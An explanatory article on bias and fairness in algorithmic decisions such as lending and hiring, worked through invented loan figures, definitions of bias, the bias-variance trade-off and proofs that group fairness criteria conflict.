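# Bias and unfairness in algorithmic decisions made under uncertainty

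## How a learned decision system works and where uncertainty enters

A learned decision system is software that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan, succeed in a job or commit another offence, and turns the estimate into a decision about that person. It derives its rules from records of earlier people whose outcomes are known, rather than following rules written by hand. Credit scores are the most familiar case. Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, a review for the European Commission, adds hiring, mortality predictions for acutely ill patients and risk ratings of criminal defendants. Critics often call these systems biased, a word with several meanings. Much of the trouble they point to arises because the decision comes before the outcome and the records behind it are incomplete.

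Over 90% of US employers screen or rank job applicants with algorithms, according to an estimate cited in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all scored by one vendor. Since 2023 recruiters have also used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to extract requirements from job descriptions and to compare and re-rank candidates, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). It is harder to say how routine this has become. Of 1,725 respondents to the survey in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 36% used AI for human-resources work at least weekly, and 26% never did.

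### One application from start to finish

Suppose a lender uses a model to assess an application for a small loan. The form and a credit bureau supply the features, the facts that the model takes as input: income, existing debts, years in the current job, missed payments. The lender has already trained the model on past loans, using each borrower's features and a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here the label is whether the borrower defaulted, and somebody has to define default. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) analysed US credit data in which a person had defaulted if they left a debt on at least one account unpaid for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months.

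Training searches for the feature weights that best reproduce the labels. In logistic regression, a simple and common method, the model adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that this applicant would repay. Suppose her score is 0.85 and the lender accepts everyone who scores at least 0.8, so she gets the loan. Two years later she has repaid or defaulted, the lender adds her case to its records, and the weights shift slightly at the next retraining. If she had scored 0.75, the lender would have refused her and would have no outcome to add.

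In the hiring system in Bommasani and colleagues' data, applicants played up to 16 online games, and a model converted their play into a score from 0 to 1. The system labeled anyone who scored below 0.5 "do not recommend", which happened to about 42% of applications. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so a hiring manager was unlikely to look at one that scored below 0.5.

### The break-even threshold

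Let a repaid loan earn the lender 1 unit and a default cost it 4. If an applicant repays with probability p, the lender's expected profit on the loan is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

which is zero when p is 0.8. The applicant at 0.85 is worth a quarter of a unit on average, and an applicant at 0.75 loses the lender the same amount. For any gain and loss the break-even point is

threshold = loss / (gain + loss)

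and a default that costs ten times what a repaid loan earns pushes it up to 10/11, or about 0.91. The simulated lender in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) works with that ratio and lends only above roughly 0.9.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general rule for two-way decisions with unequal costs. He showed that it can be rational to act as if the less likely outcome were true, which applicants may find hard to accept. Someone who scores 0.75 is three times as likely to repay as to default, but the lender still refuses the loan. Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different baselines. Refusing a loan leaves the lender's cash unchanged whether the applicant would have repaid or defaulted, so both kinds of refusal count as zero. A lender that counts forgone profit as a cost has to measure every other entry from the same baseline,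 or its totals will be inconsistent.

The rule rests on assumptions that Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) set out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. The score must equal the true probability. The lender must be risk-neutral, caring only about average profit, and must face the same gain and loss on every applicant. It also needs enough capital to fund everyone above the threshold, and the value of one loan must not depend on who gets the others. If these assumptions hold, the best threshold depends only on the gain and the loss. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that the same threshold therefore maximises the lender's return within each group.

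*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026), a study of credit lending, lists risk appetite, product design, market conditions and supervisory requirements among the influences on the cut-offs used in practice. Error rates that an auditor computes from accept-or-refuse decisions therefore depend on both the model and the cut-off.

### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 applicants, with invented figures, and imagine that someone could see what each of them would do with a loan.

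| Decision | Score | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.95 | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Accept | 0.90 | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| **All accepted** | | **560** | **40** | **600** |
| Refuse | 0.70 | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Refuse | 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **All refused** | | **240** | **160** | **400** |
| **Everyone** | | **800** | **200** | **1,000** |

The base rate, the share of all applicants who would repay, is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of true defaulters whom the lender accepts, which is 40 out of 200, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of true repayers whom it refuses, which is 240 out of 800, or 30%. Both rates divide by the number of applicants with the same true outcome, which is easy to confuse with the number who received the same decision. Dividing the 240 by all 400 refusals instead gives the share of refused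 applicants who would have repaid, which is 60%.

Whom an error harms depends on what counts as "positive". In lending, where a positive is an applicant predicted to repay, a false negative harms the applicant and a false positive mostly harms the lender, though a default also damages the borrower's credit record. In Tolan's main example, a tool that predicts reoffending, a positive is a defendant marked as high risk, so a false positive harms the defendant.

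Calibration means that scores match frequencies, so about 70% of people with a score of 70% repay. Every row of the table meets this standard, since 380 of 400 is 95%, 140 of 200 is 70%, and so on. Calibration is a weak requirement, because a model that gave all 1,000 applicants a score of 80% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them. Corbett-Davies and Goel note more generally that a calibrated score need not be close to a person's true risk.

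The lender's profit at the 0.8 threshold is 560 − (4 × 40), or 400 units. Lending to everyone would earn nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would add 140 repayers and 60 defaulters, reducing profit to 300 units. The false negative rate would fall from 30% to 12.5%, but the false positive rate would rise from 20% to 50%. With a fixed model, moving the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

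A working lender observes only the accepted row, as Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, where they set decisions against outcomes in the same way. The lender knows that 560 loans were repaid and 40 were not, and it can check calibration at 0.90 and 0.95. It cannot calculate the base rate or either error rate, because each requires a number from the refused rows.

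### Chance, ignorance and unknown odds

Two borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes because one of them falls ill. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. If 20 of 25 comparable past borrowers repaid, the best estimate of the repayment rate is 80%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 96%. If 2,000 of 2,500 repaid, the interval narrows to between about 78% and 82%, although one borrower in five still defaults.

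The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what information the lender uses. In the earlier example, the lender refused all 200 applicants at 0.70. If it then examined bank transactions, it might find that 100 of them repay at a rate of 90% and the other 100 at 50%. The same 140 people would repay as before, but the lender could now accept the first 100 and earn 50 units from them. Part of what had looked like chance was missing information. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) argues for this reason that neither category is absolute. It adds that extra features tend to reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit. In the example, each new estimate is based on half as many past cases.

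*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some epistemic uncertainty can't be reduced by any amount of data from the usual source, only by data from a different one. Textbooks often define "epistemic" more simply, as "reducible with more data". A lender with a fixed threshold is in a similar position. A million more loans to people who score above 0.8 would teach it little about applicants at 0.70, while a few hundred loans to people below the threshold would teach it a lot.

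All of this assumes that there is a probability to estimate. Economists distinguish risk, where the odds are known or calculable, from uncertainty in a stricter sense, where they are not. A lender with decades of stable records faces something close to risk. A lender offering a type of loan that is new to a country faces uncertainty, as does any lender in the first weeks of an unprecedented economic shock. Logistic regression returns a number between 0 and 1 in either case, so its output doesn't show which one applies. Under this stricter uncertainty, the formula 5p − 4 is of little help because nobody has a reliable estimate of p.

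A risk-neutral lender deciding on a single loan can ignore how uncertain its estimate of p is. Expected profit rises linearly with p, so an estimate of 0.82 is worth as much from 25 past cases as from 2,500. Uncertainty matters if the lender dislikes risk, as Corbett-Davies and Goel note, and the lender may then hold a group with fewer past cases to a stricter standard. It also matters if the lender expects similar applicants in the future, because the outcome of an uncertain loan improves later decisions.

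### Six points of entry

Lee and colleagues follow a system from design to retraining and find uncertainty entering at six places. On the loan example they look like this:

1. Desired state of the world: discrimination in the job market may have reduced women's actual ability to repay, and the lender has to decide whether to take that inequality as given or to correct for it.
2. Data collection: people whom banks turned away for decades seldom appear in the loan records, and the lender does not know how far, or in which direction, their absence skews the model.
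3. Measurement: "years in the current job" is meant to capture steady income, but it understates the steadiness of someone who has moved between short contracts without a gap in pay.
4. The model: a formula that gives each debt the same weight at every income may miss that debts weigh far more heavily on the poor.
5. The single prediction: two applicants both score 0.78, but the plausible range is 0.76 to 0.80 for one and 0.60 to 0.96 for the other, because the records hold few people like her.
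6. Feedback after deployment: the lender never finds out whether the applicant it refused at 0.75 would have repaid.

Lee and colleagues call the first four "global", meaning they affect the whole system, and the last two "local", meaning they affect a person or subgroup. This division is useful because an auditor would address global problems by returning to the design and data, and local ones while the system runs.

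Lee and colleagues also class the first four as epistemic, but that label is hard to justify for the desired state of the world. They grant that the question is partly a subjective judgement with no single answer, and no amount of loan data will settle how much of a pay gap a lender ought to offset. The model is also a less clear-cut case than it looks. More data will not fix a formula of the wrong shape, though a different formula might. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, describes rival schools of thought that classify this error in opposite ways.

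A lender's prediction for a single applicant is uncertain partly because the outcome depends on chance and partly because the lender's estimate is imprecise, though the estimate improves over the years as similar people borrow. Language models add another source of uncertainty, because the score can change even when the applicant's file has not, so an applicant near a cut-off could pass on one run and fail on the next. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of four models that assess CVs, ran each of 210 CVs through each model 20 times to allow for this variation, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

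Lee and colleagues have the most difficulty with feedback. It is a form of ignorance, which more data could reduce, yet they describe the missing outcome as "unobservable in principle". That is right for one refused person, since nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she never had, but it is too pessimistic for the class of people who score 0.70. The lender can approve some of them and see whether they repay, a practice known as exploration. In the running example, each such loan would cost the lender half a unit on average.

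## What is meant by bias

Someone who calls a lender's system biased may mean that its scores are too low, that it holds one group to a stricter standard, or that its refusals prolong an old injustice. The entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes all of these in one definition, which covers "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" results. But inaccuracy and injustice are separate faults. Either can occur without the other, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

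### Five uses of the word

Statistical bias is the difference between an estimator's average value and the true value, where an estimator is any method of calculating an unknown quantity from a sample. For example, a lender might estimate a group's repayment rate from past borrowers. If its method would give 75% on average across all possible samples, and the true rate is 80%, the method has a bias of −5 percentage points. An estimate that is wrong because of a single unlucky sample has an error, but this does not make the method biased. Statisticians also call data biased if they do not represent the intended population, according to the Statistics.com column *Word of the Week*.

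Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that a learner brings to its data and needs in order to learn anything from them. Suppose a lender has records of four borrowers. Two earned over $30,000, had never missed a payment and repaid their loans. The other two earned less, had missed payments and defaulted. The rules "lend to people who earn over $30,000" and "lend to people who have never missed a payment" both fit these records perfectly. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has missed a payment would get a loan under the first rule but not the second, and the records give no reason to prefer either rule.

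The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that many generalisations always fit the same data, so a learner needs an inductive bias, which is some other reason to prefer one, such as simplicity or knowledge of the field (retold in Waters and Honenberger, 2025, *AI biases as asymmetries*). Logistic regression, for example, assumes that the weighted features add up. *The Importance of Being Partial* (Antony, 2022) traces the idea back to David Hume, who saw that nobody can learn from experience that the future will resemble the past, because learning from experience already assumes it. Every lender that trains on old loans makes that assumption. Waters and Honenberger caution that, of all the rules that fit the past, at least one will get every new case wrong. A bad inductive bias can therefore be worse than making no prediction.

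Psychologists use "cognitive bias" for a systematic departure of human judgement from a standard of good reasoning. Stafford's *Good bias* points out that this standard often comes from logic or probability. For example, a gambler may feel that tails is due after a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, although the chance of tails is still 50%. A loan officer who turns someone down because last week's defaults are fresh in her memory is using the availability heuristic, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's term for judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Kahneman and Tversky treated such habits as systematic errors, but Gerd Gigerenzer answered that mental shortcuts are often well adapted to complicated surroundings. In unstable conditions, a simple rule may be more accurate than an elaborate one. Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024) connects this dispute to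 the wider question of whether bias is bad by definition.

Unequal treatment means handling people differently, and it is what most people mean by racial or gender bias. It isn't always wrong. Waters and Honenberger point out that a hospital should give more care to patients with higher medical risk. An unjust outcome is a distribution of loans, jobs or care that people should not have to accept, however it came about.

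A biased process can produce an unbiased outcome. Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a poll confined to one city, where the sample happens to mirror the whole US population. A properly random sample can also turn out to be unrepresentative.

### The legal pair

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. An example is a lender that accepts men at a score of 0.80 but women only at 0.85. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than others without adequate justification. For example, a lender that refuses everyone who has spent more than a year out of work will exclude more women if more women take time off to raise children. Whether this counts as disparate impact depends on how well the lender can justify the rule,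 for instance by showing that such gaps predict default.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, associates disparate treatment with the process and disparate impact with the outcome, and shows how equal outcomes can hide unequal treatment. A lending model might give women extra credit for long service in a job and mark them down for part-time work. If the two effects cancel out, women and men get loans at the same rate, yet individual women gain or lose under rules the model does not apply to men. Ferrara also counts indirect dependence on a trait, through features that stand in for it, as unequal treatment, which is broader than the legal idea of acting because of the trait.

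On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a new rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US federal law against discrimination in lending. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (Husch Blackwell, 2026) reports that the agency now holds, for the first time in nearly 50 years, that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. The agency adopted the rule as proposed, effective July 21, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws (Mondaq, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, 2026), and the courts may not accept the agency's reading of the Act (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

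### Looking for one definition

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias as deviation from a standard, which is broad enough to cover all these uses. The standard may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind, and the same thing can meet one standard while deviating from another. For example, a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may learn a model of driving that is unbiased for Pittsburgh but biased for the United States as a whole. In figures the paper cites, women made up 7.8% of US aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both numbers deviate from women's share of the population, but calling either a moral bias also requires knowing how it arose and having a view about how jobs ought to be distributed.

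Danks and London also sort biases by where they enter. In the loan example, the training data might come from a single city. The model might use information it should not use, or lack information that would make it more accurate. The lender might deliberately choose a statistically biased estimator, or use the model in a country it wasn't designed for. A loan officer might misread what the score means.

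Meeting one standard sometimes requires deviating from another. If sex helps to predict repayment but the law forbids lenders to use it, a lender that obeys the law gets less accurate scores. Danks and London describe a similar choice in health care. A system trained on accurate records of an unjust pattern of care may perpetuate that pattern, so its developers might deliberately train it on data that show care as it should be.

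Waters and Honenberger object that the definition is too broad. Every crime deviates from a standard of legal behaviour, and a run too slow to pass an athletic tryout deviates from a standard of performance, but nobody would call either biased.

Kelly (2022) gives a narrower account in *Bias*, a philosophical study of the concept. He describes bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. When the word is used as a criticism, he requires the norm to be genuine, meaning one that people ought to follow, rather than a convention or a statistical average. Kishore (2024), in a review also titled *Bias*, gives the example of an Uber driver who cancels every request from a Black woman. The driver systematically breaks a genuine moral norm.

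Defining bias as a systematic departure from a norm excludes random mistakes, but it still includes some regular mistakes that few people would call bias, such as always making the same slip in long division. Kelly discusses this example and replies that he is sharpening the concept for theoretical use and doesn't claim to give necessary and sufficient conditions. He also observes that typical cases of bias violate a norm of symmetry, which requires treating like cases alike.

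A critical review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the objection with a basketball referee who has misunderstood a rule. He wrongly penalises the attacker whenever a defender moves into the attacker's path, and he does this to both teams equally. Kelly's main account classes this referee as biased because he systematically departs from the rules, but most people would consider him just incompetent. The idea of symmetry fits that judgement better, since he treats the teams alike.

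Defining bias as a break in symmetry also covers uses of the word that imply no criticism. A biased coin breaks the symmetry between heads and tails, but calling it biased doesn't criticize it. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that "bias" has a neutral sense, and Kelly (2025), in *In Defense of Bias*, resists his suggestion that every such use is a misuse. Whichever of them is right about ordinary English, statisticians and machine-learning researchers routinely use the word neutrally, and a reader who takes "biased estimator" as a criticism will misunderstand them.

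Johnson starts from inductive bias. On her account, a bias is whatever takes a person or machine from evidence that fits several conclusions to just one of them. For example, people see shading as depth because their visual system works as if light comes from above, which is usually true. A stereotype similarly takes an evaluator from "she is a woman" to "she is unsuited to mathematics". This account explains how eyesight, prejudice and algorithms can all involve bias, but it needs a separate theory of which biases are bad. Kelly objects that many standard cases of bias do not involve such a gap in the evidence. A loan officer who turns down an applicant out of dislike, despite ample proof that she is reliable, seems to be one such case.

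### Bias as broken symmetry

Waters and Honenberger define bias solely in terms of Kelly's idea of symmetry, as a "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". Under this definition, many biases are harmless or useful. A model of an unequal world has to contain inequalities to be accurate, and any system that ranks one thing above another has to treat the two differently.

They give three reasons for finding a bias unacceptable. An error bias makes some part of the system represent what it is supposed to represent less accurately. An unfair inequality bias distributes resources unfairly between people or groups. A process bias departs from a valid ideal of how to reason or decide, such as the rules of logic. One bias can be of several kinds. In their example, a food charity has promised to rank requests by severity of need and then by distance, but it puts applications from certain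 places last however severe the need. The charity is breaking its own procedure and may also be treating those applicants unfairly.

This definition is hard to apply to a uniform error. For example, a model might overstate everyone's probability of repayment by 5 percentage points, so that a true 0.70 becomes 0.75 and a true 0.90 becomes 0.95. A statistician would call the model biased. The lender also loses a quarter of a unit on average by lending to an applicant who scores 0.80, because the true probability is 0.75. But the model treats everyone alike, so it is not obvious which symmetry it breaks.

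In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Waters and Honenberger considered a case of this kind, in which someone adds the same value to every data point. They answered that the addition is unequal in proportion, because it raises small values by a larger percentage than big ones. Here, 5 points is about 7% of 0.70 but less than 6% of 0.90. But one can find an inequality in almost any error by choosing the right measure. For example, a model that raised every probability by a tenth of its value would be equal in proportion but unequal in points. The preprint also treats the match between a model and the thing it represents as a symmetry. That makes the uniform error a bias, but it would also make a random error a bias, and an athlete could complain of bias because her time failed to match the qualifying time. The definition is then as wide as the one it was meant to replace.

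The phrase "contextually relevant" is supposed to prevent this, but someone must still decide which symmetries are relevant. For the uniform error, the relevant standard seems to be accuracy. Like the mistaken referee, the model makes the same error about everyone, yet statisticians call the model biased, while basketball fans would not call the referee biased. A single definition probably cannot fit both uses of the word. The three reasons for finding a bias unacceptable are more useful than the definition and do not depend on it.

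### An accurate injustice and a harmless bias

Two nurses do the same work at different hospitals and apply for the same loan. One hospital underpays women, so its nurse has less money left each month for repayments. Her true probability of repaying is 0.76, the other nurse's is 0.84, and the model estimates both exactly. With its threshold of 0.8, the lender refuses the underpaid nurse and accepts the other. The scores contain no statistical bias, so better data would not help, but the refusal turns unfair pay into unequal access to credit. If the lender approved the loan anyway, it would lose 0.2 units on average and the pay gap would remain.

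People disagree about whether a decision-maker who only passes on somebody else's injustice is biased. Johnson imagines an evaluator, Dr. R, who judges applicants to a graduate programme only by standardised test scores and avoids any information about gender. Suppose women score lower because they have less access to test preparation. If bias is only a matter of beliefs and attitudes, Dr. R is not biased. Johnson argues that the evaluation can still be a form of gender bias, because the unequal access explains both why women score lower and how Dr. R's method excludes them.

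An estimate can be biased without wronging anyone. Suppose a lender wants to know how much its monthly losses vary and has 12 months of figures. The obvious method is to average the squared differences between each month's losses and the 12-month average. If the months are independent, this understates the true variance by one-twelfth on average, because the 12 figures lie closer to their own average than to the true one. Dividing the sum of the squares by 11 instead of 12 removes the bias. The choice of divisor doesn't affect any applicant's score. If the losses follow a bell curve, the biased method has an expected squared error about 12% smaller than the unbiased one.

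### Bias, variance and noise

A biased method can be more accurate because bias is only one part of error. Let p be an applicant's true probability of repaying and let y be the outcome, 1 for repayment and 0 for default. Let e be the estimate that the lender gets from its particular sample of past loans, and m the average of such estimates over all the samples it might have drawn. The error then splits into three pieces:

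y − e = (y − p) + (p − m) + (m − e)

Now square both sides and average over samples and outcomes. The products of different pieces average to zero, because y is as likely to land above p as chance dictates, whatever the sample, and e falls around its own average m. Only the squares remain:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

The bias is m − p, the difference between the average estimate across samples, m, and the true probability of the outcome, p. The variance is the average squared distance of an estimate e from m, which measures how much the estimate would change with a different sample. The noise is the aleatoric uncertainty in the outcome, p(1 − p), which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for an applicant with p = 0.8.

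Leaving noise aside, an estimator's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. An estimator with a bias of 0 and a variance of 9 therefore has an expected squared error of 9, while another estimator of the same quantity, with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4, has one of 1² + 4 = 5. The biased estimator is wrong on average, but it is usually closer to the truth because it reacts less to random variation in the sample. Waters and Honenberger trace the use of this trade-off between bias and variance in machine learning to a 1992 paper by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat. The trade-off matters most when data are scarce or noisy, and common techniques exploit it, such as discarding outliers or stopping training early.

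The gain depends on choosing a suitable bias. With a bias of 3 instead of 1, the second estimator would have an error of 13, making it the worse of the two. Waters and Honenberger also stress that such a bias is valuable only as a means. An estimator with the same low variance and less bias would be better.

### A small group pulled towards the average

Lenders often have few records for some groups, and a standard remedy is to pull each small group's estimate towards the average for the whole population. In an invented example, a lender sorts applicants with short credit histories by occupation and has records of 25 past borrowers in each occupation. Overall, 70% of these applicants repay. The occupations' true repayment rates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.

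Each occupation's own record is an unbiased estimate of its rate. With only 25 borrowers per occupation, the variance averages about 83 squared points, so an estimate is typically off by about 9 points. The lender could instead use the midpoint between the occupation's record and the overall 70%. Halving the weight of the record cuts the variance to a quarter, or about 21, but it biases each estimate by half the distance between the occupation's true rate and 70%. The squared bias averages 9, so the expected squared error falls from 83 to about 30.

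Suppose that paramedics are an exception and truly repay at a rate of 86%. The estimate from their own record has no bias and a variance of about 48. The midpoint has a variance of only 12, but its bias is −8 points, which adds 64 and brings the total to 76. Using the midpoint improves the estimates on average, but it makes this one worse and tends to set it too low. On average it puts paramedics at 78%, just below the lender's threshold, so the lender tends to refuse people who would earn it 0.3 units per loan.

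A lender interested only in average accuracy would pull each occupation's estimate even harder towards the average for everyone with a short credit history. The error is smallest when the occupation's own record has a weight of 36 / (36 + 83), or about 30%, where 36 is the variance of the true rates between occupations and 83 is the sampling variance of the record. With 2,500 past borrowers in each occupation, that weight rises to about 98% and the estimate for paramedics is nearly right. The lender could also pull the paramedics' estimate towards the average for other health workers, which would help if health workers repay at similar rates.

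### What a claim of bias must specify

Danks and London call the bare accusation that an algorithm is biased "uninformative", because it does not identify the standard, the size of the departure from it, or the reason to object to that departure. For the paramedics, the standard is that each occupation's estimated repayment rate should match its true rate, and the estimate is on average 8 points too low. A critic could argue that this is wrong because the lender turns away reliable borrowers on account of how other people repay. If the lender answers that its method is more accurate over all occupations together, it accepts the standard and the departure, and disputes only whether the departure is wrong.

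The underpaid nurse's complaint rests on the moral standard that women should not lose access to credit because an employer underpaid them. A lender does not answer this complaint by showing that its scores are accurate. A critic who compares whole groups also has to choose what should be equal, such as acceptance rates or error rates, and these standards often conflict.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, critics argue that the term "algorithmic bias" is so abstract that it makes racism or misogyny easier to accept and makes harms look like accidental side effects. Stating the specific wrong also answers this objection. A critic who thinks that a lender is continuing a history of racial exclusion can say so and point to the decisions that continue it.

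## Fairness criteria and why they conflict

A lender can treat two groups equally in one respect and unequally in another. The main ways of comparing groups have been written as formulas, and in 2016 several researchers proved that a lender can rarely satisfy them all at once.

Adding a second group to the earlier example shows why. The original 1,000 applicants are group A, and another 1,000 are group B. In group B, 200 applicants score 0.90, 100 score 0.70 and 700 score 0.50. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so 180, 70 and 350 of the group B applicants, respectively, would repay. The lender accepts everyone who scores at least 0.8.

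| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (would repay) | 80% | 60% |
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 20% |
| Accepted applicants who repay | 93% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 70% |

The lender has applied one rule to everyone, using equally reliable scores, and the groups still differ on every row.

### Criteria for groups

In the formulas below, G is a person's group, S the score, D the decision (1 for accept, 0 for refuse) and Y the outcome (1 for repay, 0 for default). The vertical bar means "among", so P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the lender accepts.

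Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

In US law, a ratio of acceptance rates below 80% often counts as a sign of discrimination (Kasy 2024, *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*). Here the ratio is one third. Even a lender that could foresee every outcome would violate demographic parity, because it would accept 80% of group A and 60% of group B.

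Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

The lender violates both. Someone who would repay has a 70% chance of refusal in group B and a 30% chance in group A.

Predictive parity requires that accepted applicants repay equally often in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

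This share is called the positive predictive value, or PPV.

Calibration within groups applies the same idea to every score s, and not only to the final decision:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a weaker version that requires only the first equality. She also points out that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity once someone applies a threshold to it. Predictive parity fails here because accepted applicants repay slightly more often in group A, where most score 0.95, than in group B, where all score 0.90.

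Calibration does not rule out deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants, who mostly live in areas with high default rates. The bank scores everyone by postcode alone and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups, but the bank turns away many creditworthy Black applicants whom it could easily have identified. The illegal practice of redlining worked in much the same way.

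### Criteria for individuals

Group criteria compare averages. Individual fairness, which Dwork and co-authors proposed in 2012, compares pairs of people and requires a decision-maker to treat similar people similarly. Someone must first define a distance d that measures how much two applicants differ for the purpose at hand. Kasy then writes the criterion as

P(D = 1 | X = x) ≈ P(D = 1 | X = x′) whenever d(x, x′) ≈ 0

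where x and x′ are the two applicants' features. If distance means difference in score, a sharp threshold violates this, since the lender accepts an applicant at 0.801 and refuses one at 0.799. To comply, it would have to let the chance of acceptance rise gradually with the score and decide some cases by lottery.

Choosing the distance is harder, because people who disagree about whether a career break should count against an applicant will also disagree about which applicants are similar. The criterion also doesn't limit how differently the lender can treat dissimilar applicants, so it doesn't address objections to the gap itself between groups A and B.

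Counterfactual fairness, from Kusner and co-authors (2017), requires that a person would have received the same decision as a member of a different group:

D(as a member of A) = D(as a member of B), for the same person

*Fairness and Machine Fairness* interprets counterfactual fairness to mean that a prediction fails if any variable behind it depends on the protected trait. The nurse's hospital underpays women, so if she had been a man, it would have paid her more and her score would have been higher. The refusal is therefore counterfactually unfair, even if the model isn't given her sex. Kasy describes a narrower causal test that holds a person's other features fixed. The refusal passes that test because a man with the same pay would get the same score.

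The causal criteria depend on a comparison nobody can observe. Some scholars doubt that it makes sense to ask what would happen if only a person's race changed. Researchers can, however, change what a decision-maker perceives. In audit studies, they send employers job applications that differ only in a name or another hint of the applicant's group.

### The arithmetic of the conflict

Chouldechova showed that predictive parity and equalised odds conflict by working out how the error rates depend on the base rate. In a group of N people with base rate p,

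true positives = N × p × (1 − FNR)

false positives = N × (1 − p) × FPR

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Since PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for every true positive. Dividing the second line by the first must give the same ratio, and solving for FPR yields

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

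Suppose that two groups both have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, but their base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. The false positive rates are then

1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05

Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, 500 would repay. The lender accepts 400 of them and, with a PPV of 0.8, also accepts 100 of the 500 who would default, or 20%. Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.2, it accepts 160 repayers and 40 of the 800 defaulters, or 5%. These percentages follow arithmetically from the base rates, the PPV and the share of repayers accepted, so a better training method cannot make them equal while those quantities stay the same.

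Without perfect prediction, the formula allows both groups to have the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate in only one case, when the lender accepts no defaulters. PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in both groups, and the lender can equalise the false negative rates as well. The lender would have to be extremely cautious to avoid every defaulter.

Otherwise the groups must differ in their false negative rates, false positive rates or PPVs. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPVs differ, which a decision-maker can do by using a separate cut-off for each group. Keeping the PPVs equal can greatly increase one kind of error. In her figures for a criminal risk tool, giving Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants at the same PPV would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended,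 up from 28%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores, with no threshold involved. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who would repay have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who would default have the same average score in each group.

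All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who would repay. Let x be the average score of the defaulters and y that of the repayers. Per person, the total is then

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

This becomes x = 4(1 − y) for group A and x = 1.5(1 − y) for group B. Balance requires the same x and y in both groups, and the two lines meet only at x = 0 and y = 1, where every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. The lender's scores are far from that point. Repayers average 0.84 in group A and 0.64 in group B, and defaulters average 0.65 in group A and 0.54 in group B.

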